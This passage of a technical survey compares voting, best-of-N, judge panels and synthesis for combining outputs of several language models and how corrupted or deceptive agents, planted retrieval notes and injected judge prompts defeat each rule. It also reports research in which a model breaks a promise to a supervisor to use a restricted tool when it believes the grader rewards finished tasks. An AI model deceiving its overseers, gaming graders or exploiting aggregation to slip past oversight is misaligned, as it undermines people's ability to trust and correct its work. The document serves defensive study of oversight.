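Jinnai and colleagues proposed regularized best-of-N, which ranks each candidate by the judge's score plus $\beta$ times the candidate's average similarity to the pool. This favors candidates near the center of the pool. They tested it with up to 128 responses per prompt and three reward models as judges. The judges were weak. On one dataset, their rankings correlated only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of a stronger reward model, which was used as the ground truth. Regularized best-of-N beat both plain best-of-N and choosing the medoid in most settings, and about ten example prompts were enough to choose a good $\beta$. The researchers also tried a penalty based on how improbable a response was under the base model, but it rarely helped. They note that such a measure treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as completely different outputs.

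The similarity term gives only limited protection against an attack. Jinnai and colleagues measure similarity by cosine, which lies between −1 and 1, so the bonuses of two candidates differ by at most $2\beta$. A corrupted candidate wins whenever its score exceeds every honest candidate's score by more than $2\beta$. If the judge's scores have no upper limit, one corrupted sample is still enough for the attack to succeed, as in plain best-of-N.

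*Majority of the Bests* starts from the observation that best-of-N is itself a gamble, because another pool would often have a different winner. For about 175 of 500 mathematics questions, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of success. The method estimates which answer would win most often:

1. Draw $m$ candidates from the pool at random, with replacement.
2. Record the final answer of the one with the highest score.
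3. Repeat about 10,000 times and return the most frequent answer.

The draws have to be much smaller than the pool. With $m = N$, the top-scoring candidate would appear in about 63% of the draws and win each of those, so the method would return the same answer as best-of-N. A draw size of $\sqrt{N}$ worked well in the experiments.

Small draws also make the rule harder to attack. With 128 candidates and $m = 11$, the top-scoring candidate appears in only 8% of the draws. An adversary whose candidates always get the highest scores would need eight of them, about 6% of the pool, all with the same answer, to win more than half the draws. Fewer could be enough if the honest answers were divided. The same adversary would need only one candidate to win under best-of-N, and about half the pool to win a vote if the honest samples all agreed.

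The method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, model and reward model. The table gives its accuracy with 128 candidates on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| Model and reward model | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted best-of-N | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ArmoRM | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 55.0% | 52.9% | 56.2% | 57.5% |
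| Qwen2.5 3B, GRM | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |

A plain vote, which needs no judge, also beat best-of-N in five of the six combinations tried on this benchmark, so much of the gain seems to come simply from counting agreement. As is usual with such counts, if a wrong answer is the most likely winner, the method returns it almost every time, while best-of-N would sometimes be right by luck. Like a vote, the method also needs short final answers that can match exactly.

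The Radial Consensus Score relaxes the need for exact matches. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, convert each final answer into a vector $u_i$ of length 1 that represents its meaning. They compute a weighted center and return the candidate closest to it:

$$c = \sum_i p_i u_i, \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\min_{a_i} \lVert u_i - c \rVert.$$

The weights $p_i$ can be equal or depend on how often an answer occurs, how similar it is to the others or the probability the model assigns to it. In the code review example, this rule could group "unsafe", "needs changes" and "do not merge" as one position if their vectors are closer to one another than to the vector for "safe".

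Averaged over five benchmarks with Qwen2.5 3B, majority vote was right 51.6% of the time, the medoid variant 55.6% and the equal-weight version 57.0%. The last two rules should pick the same answer when their weights are equal. The medoid variant, as defined in the paper, picks the candidate with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the others. For vectors of length 1, that sum equals $2 - 2\,u_j \cdot c$, so it is smallest for the candidate closest to the center, which the equal-weight version also picks. The gap between their scores presumably comes from an implementation detail, such as distances that were not squared.

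Selecting among several answers didn't always beat taking one. With Llama 3.2 3B, the model's single most likely answer was right 58.3% of the time on average. The vote was right 53.6% of the time, and only the probability-weighted version of the score did better than the single answer, at 60.2%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the equal-weight version, like a vote, fails when most candidates share a wrong meaning. Weighting by similarity favors the tightest cluster whether or not it is correct, and an adversary can create a tight cluster by submitting near-copies.

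### Picking from a set is harder than comparing two

Agents' research reports are harder to judge than mathematics problems because they usually have no answer key. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took records of agents' work and had a language model insert one specific flaw into a copy of each, such as a misread source or an omitted piece of evidence. Two human annotators checked each pair. A judge passed only if it scored the original higher than the flawed copy.

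The best judges passed 45.7% of the time for flaws in reasoning, 54.5% for flaws in tool use and 47.5% for flaws in the final report. These figures can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss, because a tie counted as a failure. Judges often seem to miss the flaw entirely. The strongest models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and models released since may do better.

Best-of-N requires more than this, since the judge has to score the original above every flawed version at once. When the pool contained the original and four to seven flawed versions, accuracy fell below the level for separate pairs. The drop was largest when judges compared long records of the agents' steps, and smaller for final reports. Some drop is unavoidable. If the comparisons were independent, a judge that judged 90% of separate pairs correctly would put the original above all five flawed versions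 in a pool only 59% of the time. The actual drop should be somewhat smaller, because the original has the same score in all five comparisons. An overseer who knows only a judge's pairwise accuracy will still overestimate how well it picks from a pool.

Judges did better when they scored one step or passage at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 24.1% to 55.4% on reasoning flaws and from 32.5% to 56.9% on reports. Judging the whole text still worked better for problems such as a report that drifts off topic. A best-of-N rule can use passage scores only to rank whole candidates, while a synthesizer could use them to leave out a bad paragraph.

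### Several judges for one answer

An overseer can also ask several judges about each candidate, and must then aggregate their verdicts too. For yes/no verdicts, a vote is enough, since there is nothing to merge.

The usual argument for such a vote is the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that if the judges err independently and each is right more than half the time, a larger panel is more likely to be right. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* tested panels against prompt injection aimed at the judge. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma 3 4B judging alone, but 19.3% against a panel of seven models from different families.

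The theorem doesn't explain this improvement, because Gemma is right less than half the time under attack. Seven independent judges as easy to fool as Gemma would reach the wrong verdict about 92% of the time, more often than one such judge would. The thesis attributes the improvement to the panel's variety. Seven independent judges would do about as well as the real panel if the attack fooled each of them roughly 35% of the time. An overseer therefore has to know how often each judge resists an attack before adding more judges, and voting doesn't help against an attack that fools most of the panel.

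A plain vote also gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, estimate how good each judge is without any correct answers to compare with. The idea is that accurate judges tend to agree because they all track the truth. Suppose half the candidates are correct, each judge answers +1 or −1, and the judges' errors are independent once one knows the correct verdict. The covariance between judges 1 and 2 is then $u_1u_2$, where $u_j = 2\pi_j - 1$ and $\pi_j$ is the accuracy of judge $j$ (averaged over correct and incorrect candidates). With three judges,

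$$u_1^2 = \frac{\Sigma_{12}\,\Sigma_{13}}{\Sigma_{23}},$$

where $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance between judges $i$ and $j$. If the three covariances are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, then $u_1 = 0.8$ and the first judge is 90% accurate.

Real judges share errors, so FUSE first converts each judge's scores into yes/no verdicts, with cutoffs chosen to make the verdicts look as independent as possible. It then estimates each judge's accuracy and uses these estimates to guess which candidates are correct. It fits a weighting of the original scores to those guesses and returns the candidate with the highest weighted score. FUSE usually matched or beat WEAVER, a method that needs some labeled data, and it beat simple averages and votes everywhere except on a set of Mathematical Olympiad problems. An older method that relies more heavily on the judges being independent did worse than a simple average in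 seven of ten tests.

FUSE assumes that more than half the judges are better than chance on the question at hand. The formula gives only the square of $u_1$, so judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% produce the same covariances as judges with 10%, 20% and 30%. If most of the judges were corrupted and reported the opposite of the truth, FUSE would treat the honest judges as the inaccurate ones. Even a corrupted minority could gain influence by agreeing with one another, because FUSE can treat shared errors as a sign of accuracy.

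Written critiques rarely match, so the overseer can't combine them by majority vote. The overseer has to pick one or have a model merge several, with the same trade-off as when picking or merging candidate answers.

Combining the verdict and the critique in one response can also cause errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges write a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all, and used the verdicts to train other models on medical and scientific questions. Giving the verdict first produced the best trained model in 12 of 16 settings. It also made the critique more consistent with the verdict in seven of eight. They suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. This favors collecting and counting verdicts first and treating the critiques as a separate pool, since a critique from the losing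 side may still identify the only real defect that anyone found.

### When every candidate aims to please the grader

The calculations so far assume that flaws occur by chance. A model that learned during training what graders reward may produce these flaws on purpose, and then most of the answers in the pool can share the same flaw.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this tendency. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards some behavior $f$ while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

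$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ is the grader's preference, $D$ is the other authority's, and the rate is how often the model does $f$. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the test to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks, but 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests had an average gap of 86 points in a coding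 test, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. These were research models with implanted beliefs, so the rates don't apply to released products, but the trend during training is a reason for concern.

Suppose an overseer drew 16 samples from a model that breaks its promise 87% of the time, independently on each run. At least one sample would keep the promise with probability $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$, but a judge that rewards finished tasks would pass over that honest run. The repairs described earlier would make matters worse, because they favor typical candidates and honest runs are unusual here. Most of the pool would count as corrupted under the definition used for corrupted samples, even though no outsider tampered with it. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a good score then no longer distinguishes models that do what their developers intend from models that only do what the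 grader rewards.

### Whether a synthesizer avoids the judge's errors

A synthesizer doesn't search for the highest score, which may be partly why Fusion-of-N usually beat best-of-N. But it still selects what to keep from each candidate, and it can introduce its own errors when it does.

In the earlier example, 5% of samples contain a flaw and the pool has 16 samples. If the judge can't detect the flaw, and flawed candidates score no better or worse than others, best-of-N returns the flaw 5% of the time, the same as a single sample. Best-of-N does worse than a single sample only if the judge favors flawed candidates. A synthesizer can do worse just by overlooking the flaw. If it combined everything it read, its answer would contain the flaw whenever any candidate did, which is 56% of the time.

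Real synthesizers leave out most of what they read. Suppose a flawed passage enters the final answer with probability $c$, independently for each flawed candidate. The answer then contains the flaw with probability

$$1-(1-ec)^N.$$

With $c = 0.1$, this is 7.7%. To match the 5% of a single sample, the synthesizer would have to leave out about 94% of flawed passages. Comparing candidates may help it spot them, since a claim that appears in only one of 16 looks suspicious. It would not help with a flaw that most candidates share, as in a pool of reward-seeking runs.

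Nobody has measured $c$ for the kinds of flaws in *Time to REFLECT*. The paper's results give some reason for doubt, because its judges often failed to score a flawed report below the original, and a synthesizer is the same kind of model. If a judge were used to choose among several synthesized answers, best-of-N would again favor the one that best exploits the judge's errors.

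## Experiments with corrupted samples

An honest mistake enters a synthesized answer only if the synthesizer fails to catch it. An adversary can also write a candidate answer designed to change how the synthesizer judges all the others. Voting doesn't take arguments into account, so persuasion alone can't sway the result, but an adversary can exploit the way votes are counted.

### One deceptive agent among honest ones

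Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic tested such attacks on Mixture-of-Agents in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*. They used a 3-3-1 layout, in which three agents answer the question, three more read those answers and write improved versions, and a synthesizer turns the improved versions into the final answer.

On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1% of comparisons alone and 49.2% as the synthesizer in a system of honest agents. The researchers then instructed one second-layer agent, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, to argue against the answers it read, and allowed it to invent evidence. The win rate fell to 37.9%, so one deceptive agent among six contributors erased the gain from synthesis. In a separate series, deceptive agents filled one, two and then all three places in the second layer, and the win rate fell from 48.3% to 43.8%, 38.1% and 24.7%. With three deceptive agents, the synthesizer did worse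 than the same model answering alone.

The second test was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The synthesizer couldn't read the passage. It had to rely on arguments from the other agents, which could support an answer but not state it outright. Honest agents received both the passage and the correct answer. There were two kinds of deceptive agent:

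- A promoter receives a wrong answer in place of the right one and argues for it, without knowing that it is wrong.
- An opposer also argues against the right answer, and may make up its evidence.

Accuracy fell most when each agent had a different part of the passage. With Mixtral 8x22B as the synthesizer, it dropped from 92.8% when all the agents were honest to 44.3% when one second-layer agent was an opposer that ignored what the first layer had written. Mixtral alone, without the passage, scored 37.9%.

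This is close to a worst case, because the synthesizer could not check anything and no other agent had read the opposer's part of the passage. A synthesizer with access to the evidence might do much better. Most of the damage came from the lies rather than the missing part of the passage. When Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive agent's text entirely, accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points, depending on the synthesizer and the kind of deception.

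These experiments didn't compare synthesis with a vote. On QuALITY, a vote would have been uninformative because the honest agents already had the right answer, and two of them would have outvoted one liar every time.

### Larger synthesizers and the position of the liar

When every agent could read the full passage, a single deceptive agent did less harm, and larger synthesizers resisted it better. The table shows accuracy on QuALITY for three sizes of Llama 3.1. In the last column, two of the three opposers were in the first layer and one was in the second.

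| Synthesizer | Alone, no passage | All agents honest | One promoter | One opposer | Three opposers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 32.7% | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% | 23.0% |
| 70 billion | 46.2% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% | 39.2% |
| 405 billion | 45.9% | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% | 43.0% |

Most of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. With three opposers, even the largest model did no better than it would have by guessing from the question alone. On AlpacaEval, larger synthesizers wrote better answers, but one deceptive agent lowered their scores about as much as those of smaller ones.

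Larger deceptive agents did not always do more damage. Making one second-layer agent deceptive instead of honest lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 11.3 points when the agent was Llama 3.1 405B, 4.5 points when it was Mixtral, and 7.0 points when it was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Wolf and colleagues conclude that stronger agents deceive more effectively, but only the result for the largest model clearly supports this.

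Surprisingly, opposers lowered accuracy more when they were farther from the synthesizer. With three opposers and the 70-billion-parameter synthesizer, accuracy was 64.2% when the opposers filled the second layer and 23.2% when they filled the first. When they filled the first, the synthesizer read only texts from honest agents that knew the right answer. Those agents were instructed to consider the earlier arguments, and they evidently passed the false ones on. Opposers in the second layer were less effective because they read honest arguments first, which weakened their own. When they ignored those arguments, being close to the synthesizer made them more effective.

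An extra round of rewriting by an honest model is therefore not a safeguard in itself, because the model can repeat a falsehood, which then comes from a more trustworthy source. Faulty agents in a debate can mislead honest ones in a similar way.

### Discarding the candidate that differs

Wolf and colleagues tried four defences against the strongest attacks by a single agent. None needs to know in advance which agent is deceptive.

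| Defence | QuALITY accuracy | Share of the loss recovered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 37.9% |
| Label the clusters and let the synthesizer decide | 55% | 23% | not tested |
| Synthesize from different subsets, then vote | 61% | 35% | not applicable |
| Synthesize from different subsets, discard the smaller cluster, synthesize again | 80% | 75% | 50.1% |
| Discard the smaller cluster, then synthesize | 82% | 79% | 50.2% |
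| No deceptive agent | 92% | 100% | 49.2% |

The most effective defence, which is also among the least computationally demanding, uses selection as a filter before synthesis. It converts the three second-layer texts into vectors, divides them into two clusters by similarity, and gives only the texts in the larger cluster to the synthesizer. This recovered all of the performance lost on AlpacaEval.

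Voting over subsets did worse, probably because the deceptive text is in four of the seven non-empty subsets of the three texts. If the synthesizer accepts the false claim each time, that claim wins the vote by four to three, even though only one text in three is false.

The cluster filter has a drawback that these tests could hide. It discards a text even when all three are honest, because dividing three texts into two clusters always leaves one alone. As *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out, an honest agent can be the outlier because it saw information that the others didn't. In the code review example, a filter based on whole texts could easily keep the two corrupted copies. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) warns that rules which filter out outliers remain vulnerable to coordinated agents with very similar wrong answers. The four defences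 were tested against only one liar, so the tests didn't cover coordination.

### How a minority wins a vote by repeating itself

Coordination also helps an adversary manipulate a vote. If a program counts only identically worded answers as the same, honest answers that share a meaning but differ in wording split the vote. A minority with uniform wording can then win, as "safe" could in the code review with only two votes. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) calls this the consistent minority effect.

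Sharma tests an assistant that answers questions about company policy from a store of notes. An adversary with an ordinary user account plants one false note among ten true ones. The assistant answers each question five times, using five randomly chosen notes each time, and then takes a vote among the answers. Answers based on the false note tend to assert the same falsehood, while the others vary, particularly when they only say that the assistant doesn't know.

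A short calculation shows how much the counting method can matter. Each answer has a 5/11 chance of drawing on the false note. Suppose such an answer always repeats the falsehood in the same words and no two of the other answers match. Two false answers are then enough to win the vote by exact wording, and the chance of at least two is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{6}{11}\right)^5 - 5\cdot\tfrac{5}{11}\left(\tfrac{6}{11}\right)^4 \approx 0.75.$$

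If the vote groups answers by meaning, and the other answers all fall into one group, the falsehood wins only if at least three of the five answers contain it. The chance of that is about 0.42.

The falsehood won 14 of 15 trials (93.3%) when the program counted votes by exact wording. On the same sets of answers, it won 2 trials (13.3%) when a language model labelled the meaning of each answer and the program counted the labels. Over 450 trials, the falsehood won 37.8% of votes by meaning, close to the calculated value, so the 13.3% was low by chance. Sharma didn't repeat the vote by exact wording at that size, so the data support a reduction by a factor of roughly 2.5, not the factor of seven that the small test suggests.

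Counting votes by meaning stops differently worded versions of the same answer from splitting the vote, but it can't overturn a false answer that most samples share. When three of the 13 notes were false, most answers drew on at least one of them, and the false answer won 92.7% of votes counted by meaning. Certified defences for retrieved documents use related calculations to guarantee a limit on the effect of such attacks.

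This test has two further caveats. First, its labels were "correct", "malicious" and "neither", and an overseer who could reliably recognise a malicious answer would have little need for a vote. Grouping answers that agree with one another requires less knowledge, but it still relies on a model to read the candidates, and an adversary might fool that model. Second, a win for "neither" counts as a successful defence, although the user may learn only that the assistant doesn't know.

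### Voting and synthesis on the same pool

*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison because it applies both rules to identical answers. A council of three models, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, answered a question and then discussed it for two more rounds. In the attacks, one or two models had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer while appearing to cooperate. These models proposed a wrong answer 87% to 100% of the time, depending on the setting.

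The tests were true-or-false claims, medical research questions with three possible answers (PubMedQA), and general knowledge questions with four (MMLU).

| Test | Corrupted models | Majority vote | Mixture-of-Agents synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims | 0 of 3 | 73.4% | 71.8% |
| True-or-false claims | 1 of 3 | 57.3% | 56.1% |
| True-or-false claims | 2 of 3 | 36.9% | 48.3% |
| PubMedQA | 1 of 3 | 44.2% | 38.0% |
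| PubMedQA | 2 of 3 | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| MMLU | 1 of 3 | 67.1% | 73.3% |
| MMLU | 2 of 3 | 43.3% | 66.1% |

With one corrupted model, the vote did slightly better than synthesis on the true-or-false claims, clearly better on PubMedQA and worse on MMLU. With two, synthesis did better on all three, though barely on PubMedQA. A lighter version of the synthesis did better than the vote on the true-or-false claims and MMLU but worse on PubMedQA, whether one or two models were corrupted.

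A single corrupted model lowers the vote's accuracy so much because the honest models make mistakes too. If two honest models are each independently right 70% of the time and the third is always wrong, a vote on a true-or-false claim succeeds only when both honest models are right, which happens 49% of the time. The honest models also changed their answers under coordinated pressure during the discussion, so the share of wrong votes could exceed the share of corrupted models.

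The comparison favors synthesis because the synthesizer, GPT-4.1 mini, was a stronger model than any member of the council and could use its own knowledge to reject false arguments. This probably explains much of its lead on MMLU, where general knowledge helps most.

Stan and Napoletano also found that Self-MoA, which merges six samples from one model, scored 73.6% on the true-or-false claims however many council members were corrupted, because it did not use their answers. When they placed the same adversary inside Self-MoA's own process, its accuracy collapsed. A comparison cannot show which of two methods is more robust if the corruption reaches only one of them.

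### Learning which contributors to distrust

A vote can do far better if the overseer has a record of each contributor's past answers. Stan and Napoletano use about 25 questions with known answers to estimate each model's reliability. In the simplest form of their rule, each model's vote has the weight

$$w_i = \log\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the estimated probability that model $i$ is right. The weight is negative for a model that is usually wrong, so its support counts against an answer. For example, reliabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give weights of about −1.39, −1.39 and 0.41. If the two corrupted models call a claim true and the honest one calls it false, "false" wins easily. In fact "false" wins even if all three call the claim true. The rule then returns an answer that nobody gave, so it no longer counts as selection.

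A fuller version, which learns the pattern of each model's errors, was right on 89.2% of true-or-false claims with two of three models corrupted, compared with 75.8% with none corrupted. Accuracy was higher with corruption because when a model is almost always wrong about whether a claim is true, the opposite of its answer is almost always right.

An adversary can avoid this by answering honestly until the overseer finishes measuring, or by corrupting different models on different questions. The record also has to come from questions with known answers. A method that inferred reliability from agreement alone scored 17.8% on the true-or-false claims with two corrupted models and 0.1% on MMLU. It treated the two models that agreed with each other as the reliable ones. FUSE can fail in the same way when most judges are corrupted.

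### Selecting by score or by similarity

An overseer can't easily take a vote among long answers, so it usually either summarizes them or scores them and selects from them. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) compares several rules for combining responses on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. A manager model divides each task into smaller ones, sends each to a group of ten agents, and combines their responses into one. For each task, the researchers corrupted two agents in one of the four groups. The attacker repeatedly revised the corrupted responses using feedback from its own copy of the system.

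The rules they tested fall into three types:

- Summarization has the manager model merge all ten responses. A variant first discards responses that a detector flags as suspicious.
- Selection by score returns the response with the highest confidence or quality score. In one variant, from Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, several models score each response and the rule takes the geometric median of their scores.
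- Selection by similarity, which they call SecMAS, returns the response closest in meaning to a large group of others.

SecMAS had the lowest attack success rate under every attack, including attacks designed against it, and performed about as well as the other rules when there was no attack. All the other rules were vulnerable, with attacks succeeding up to 100% of the time when the attacker knew the honest responses, the rule and the manager model. Summarization also failed against an attacker who knew none of these. On news tasks, the final answer deviated from the correct one 61% of the time, and it matched the attacker's chosen falsehood in 49% of targeted attacks.

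Returning a candidate unchanged was not enough to stop the attacks, since selection by score failed along with summarization. Both depend on how convincing a response appears to some model. A geometric median of scores protects against a few corrupted judges, but not against a response that all the judges score highly. Selection by similarity depends on agreement between responses, which two corrupted agents out of ten can't easily fake.

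SecMAS is a relative of the medoid. With $m$ responses, of which at most $f$ are corrupted, it gives each response $k$ the score

$$S_k = \sum_{l \in N_k} \cos(e_k, e_l),$$

where $e_k$ is the vector for response $k$ and $N_k$ contains the $m-f-2$ responses most similar to it. With ten responses and two corrupted ones, each response has six neighbours. Two corrupted copies match each other perfectly, but each still needs five honest neighbours, while an honest response can take all six from the honest group.

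Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee, although it is loose. If every honest response has a cosine similarity above $1-\varepsilon$ to the correct answer, the chosen one has a similarity above $1 - C^2\varepsilon$, where

$$C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}.$$

For ten responses and two corrupted ones, $C^2$ is about 10. Honest similarities above 0.95 then guarantee a similarity of only about 0.49 for the result, so the result could be a very different text.

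The guarantee doesn't cover the code review example. With two of five reports corrupted, $m-2f-1$ is zero and each report has only one neighbour, so the two identical copies would score highest. The experiment also favoured selection by similarity, because each subtask had a reference answer and the honest responses clustered around it. SecMAS selects only the answer to each subtask. The manager model still writes the final answer from these, so an overseer would have to trust the manager.

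### Writing one answer in turns when most agents are corrupted

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) discusses corrupted majorities, using the example of a travel assistant that consults five services. Three have private instructions to recommend a sponsored hotel, and the other two object that it has too few rooms. The hotel wins the vote three to two, although the lack of rooms should have ruled it out.

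The paper proves that no rule can avoid this if it uses only the final answers and treats all agents alike and all answers alike. Suppose five agents split three to two between a right and a wrong answer, and such a rule usually returns the right answer when the three are honest. If the three are corrupted instead, the rule handles the votes the same way and usually returns the wrong answer. An aggregator has to examine the agents' reasoning to avoid this.

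The proposed method lets agents correct one another while they are still writing. Five agents take turns in a fixed order, each reading everything written so far and adding at most 100 tokens to the same answer. The method synthesizes five candidate answers this way, then selects one by majority vote. It doesn't require knowing which agents are corrupted.

The tests covered five model families and six sets of mathematics and logic problems. Each corrupted agent had a private note expressing confidence in the same wrong answer. On average, joint writing was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than a plain vote with one or two corrupted agents, and 25.1 points more accurate with three or four. In the most extreme case, with three corrupted copies of Llama 3.3 70B and a task of tracking shuffled objects, the vote was right 0.8% of the time and joint writing was right 89.1% of the time.

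Individual results varied a lot around the averages. With two corrupted agents, joint writing scored 28.2 points higher than voting on one logic test with Qwen3 30B, but 17.1 points lower on a mathematics test with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

### Why taking turns can help a minority

An honest agent can add a correct equation or point out a contradiction, and every later agent then has to continue from a text that contains it. The number of honest agents matters less than the effect of what they add. Let $R$ be the least that an honest turn improves the shared reasoning on average, and $D$ the most that a corrupted turn harms it. The reasoning then improves over a full round, on average, whenever the corrupted share of agents is below

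$$\frac{R}{R+D},$$

which exceeds one half if $R$ is greater than $D$.

A small experiment with Llama 3.3 70B on 32 mathematics questions measured the average effects. After each turn, the researchers asked an uncorrupted copy of the model how much it favored the correct answer over the planted one, as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. An honest turn raised this number by 0.352 on average, and a corrupted turn lowered it by only 0.047. A round with two honest and three corrupted turns therefore gained

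$$2 \times 0.352 - 3 \times 0.047 \approx 0.56.$$

Only 57% of the rounds ended with a gain, so the process is unreliable from one round to the next. The experiment also tested an assumption in part of the theory, that a corrupted turn does less harm when it follows an honest one. The estimate suggested that it does more harm, but was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

The more important assumption is that corrupted agents respond to correct arguments. In these tests they were ordinary models given a misleading note, and they could still recognise a correct argument. Many ignored the note. With four of five copies of Llama 4 Scout corrupted, a plain vote was still right on 87.5% of the simplest logic problems, which would be impossible if all four had followed the note. A misaligned model, or an adversary who writes the text directly, could disregard corrections, invent plausible counterarguments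 or finish the answer early. There was no sign that the last agent to write determined the result, but no agent was trying to exploit that position.

Joint writing also needs a task in which a short correction can be decisive. Such tasks are more common in mathematics and logic than in policy recommendations or code review.

### Where taking turns failed

The results were much worse when the corrupted agents received a direct command to give the wrong answer. Averaging the published results across all models and tests gives the following differences from a plain vote.

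| Corrupted agents | Joint writing minus vote, misleading note | Joint writing minus vote, direct command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 of 5 | +0.1 points | −6.5 points |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | +25.1 points | +19.0 points |

In the experiments that used a command, joint writing, in which agents take turns, let a corrupted minority spoil answers that a vote would have kept correct. The loss averaged about 11 points with two corrupted agents and reached 38.3 points on a logic test with Qwen2.5-Coder. When a majority of agents were corrupted, joint writing still did better than voting but was often wrong. Its accuracy averaged only about 17% with four of five agents corrupted, and for Qwen3 with three corrupted agents, it barely improved on the vote.

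In mixed groups, also tested with direct commands, the effect of joint writing depended on which models were corrupted. With three corrupted 70-billion-parameter models and two honest 8-billion-parameter ones, joint writing raised accuracy from 18.1% to 86.1%. With three honest large models and two corrupted small ones, it lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 83.3%. When models take turns writing, each weak model contributes to every answer instead of casting only one vote.

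An overseer who doesn't know how many agents are corrupted faces a trade-off. If the averages for direct commands applied, joint writing would be better only if the chance of a corrupted majority, given that some agents are corrupted, exceeded $6.5/(6.5+19.0)$, or about 25%. Assuming a chance that high could be reasonable when all the agents read the same untrusted document, but it would be pessimistic for independent services with separate developers.

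### Comparing the measured effects

Only two of these experiments applied different rules to the same pool. Stan and Napoletano gave the same discussions to the vote and the synthesizer, and Sharma counted the same set of answers in two ways, though only in the trial of 15. *The Consensus Trap* kept the agents and questions the same, but agents writing together necessarily produce different candidates than agents answering independently. Wang and colleagues used the same tasks and number of corrupted agents for every rule, but an attacker who knew the rule wrote different responses for each. Wolf and colleagues compared synthesis with and without deceptive agents but didn't apply a voting rule to the original pool. Readers therefore can't use the table's percentages to rank the rules across rows.

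| Rule | Kind of corruption | Measured effect | Same pool for both rules? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis, open-ended questions | 1 deceptive agent of 6 | win rate falls from 49.2% to 37.9% | no second rule | Wolf and colleagues |
| Synthesis without access to the passage | 1 opposer of 6, passage split between agents | accuracy falls from 92.8% to 44.3% | no second rule | Wolf and colleagues |
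| Vote by exact wording or by meaning | 1 false note among 11 | falsehood wins 93.3% or 13.3% of 15 trials; 37.8% of 450 by meaning | yes, in the 15 trials | Sharma |
| Majority vote or synthesis, true-or-false claims | 1 of 3 models | 57.3% or 56.1% right | yes | Stan and Napoletano |
| Majority vote or synthesis, true-or-false claims | 2 of 3 models | 36.9% or 48.3% right | yes | Stan and Napoletano |
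| Summary or selection by similarity | 2 of 10 agents in one group | similarity has the lowest attack success; summary deviates in 61% of news tasks | no, attacks could differ | Wang and colleagues |
| Joint writing or plain vote | misleading note to 1 or 2 of 5 agents | joint writing 0.1 points higher | no, same agents only | *The Consensus Trap* |
| Joint writing or plain vote | misleading note to 3 or 4 of 5 agents | joint writing 25.1 points higher | no, same agents only | *The Consensus Trap* |
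| Joint writing or plain vote | direct command to 1 or 2 of 5 agents | joint writing 6.5 points lower | no, same agents only | *The Consensus Trap* |

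## Methods that limit each source before a new answer is written

In most of the attacks on synthesis, the synthesizer read the corrupted text in full, next to the honest texts. Several defences still let the synthesizer write a new answer but limit how much any one source can affect it. Most of them come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question from documents that a search returns. The documents are the contributors, and an adversary corrupts the pool by getting a false page into the search results. An overseer could apply the same methods to reports from AI agents by treating each report as a document.

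### Answering from each passage separately

Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a single passage that tells the model to ignore the others can determine the answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduce RobustRAG, which gives each passage its own prompt and then combines the separate answers under rules that limit each one's influence. They present it as the first RAG defence with a certificate, meaning a proof that no attack of a given size can push an answer's quality below a certain level.

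On multiple-choice questions, the method chooses the answer by majority vote. Each corrupted passage can add only one vote to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if its lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of corrupted ones.

For short answers in free text, the researchers count keywords:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies that it doesn't know.
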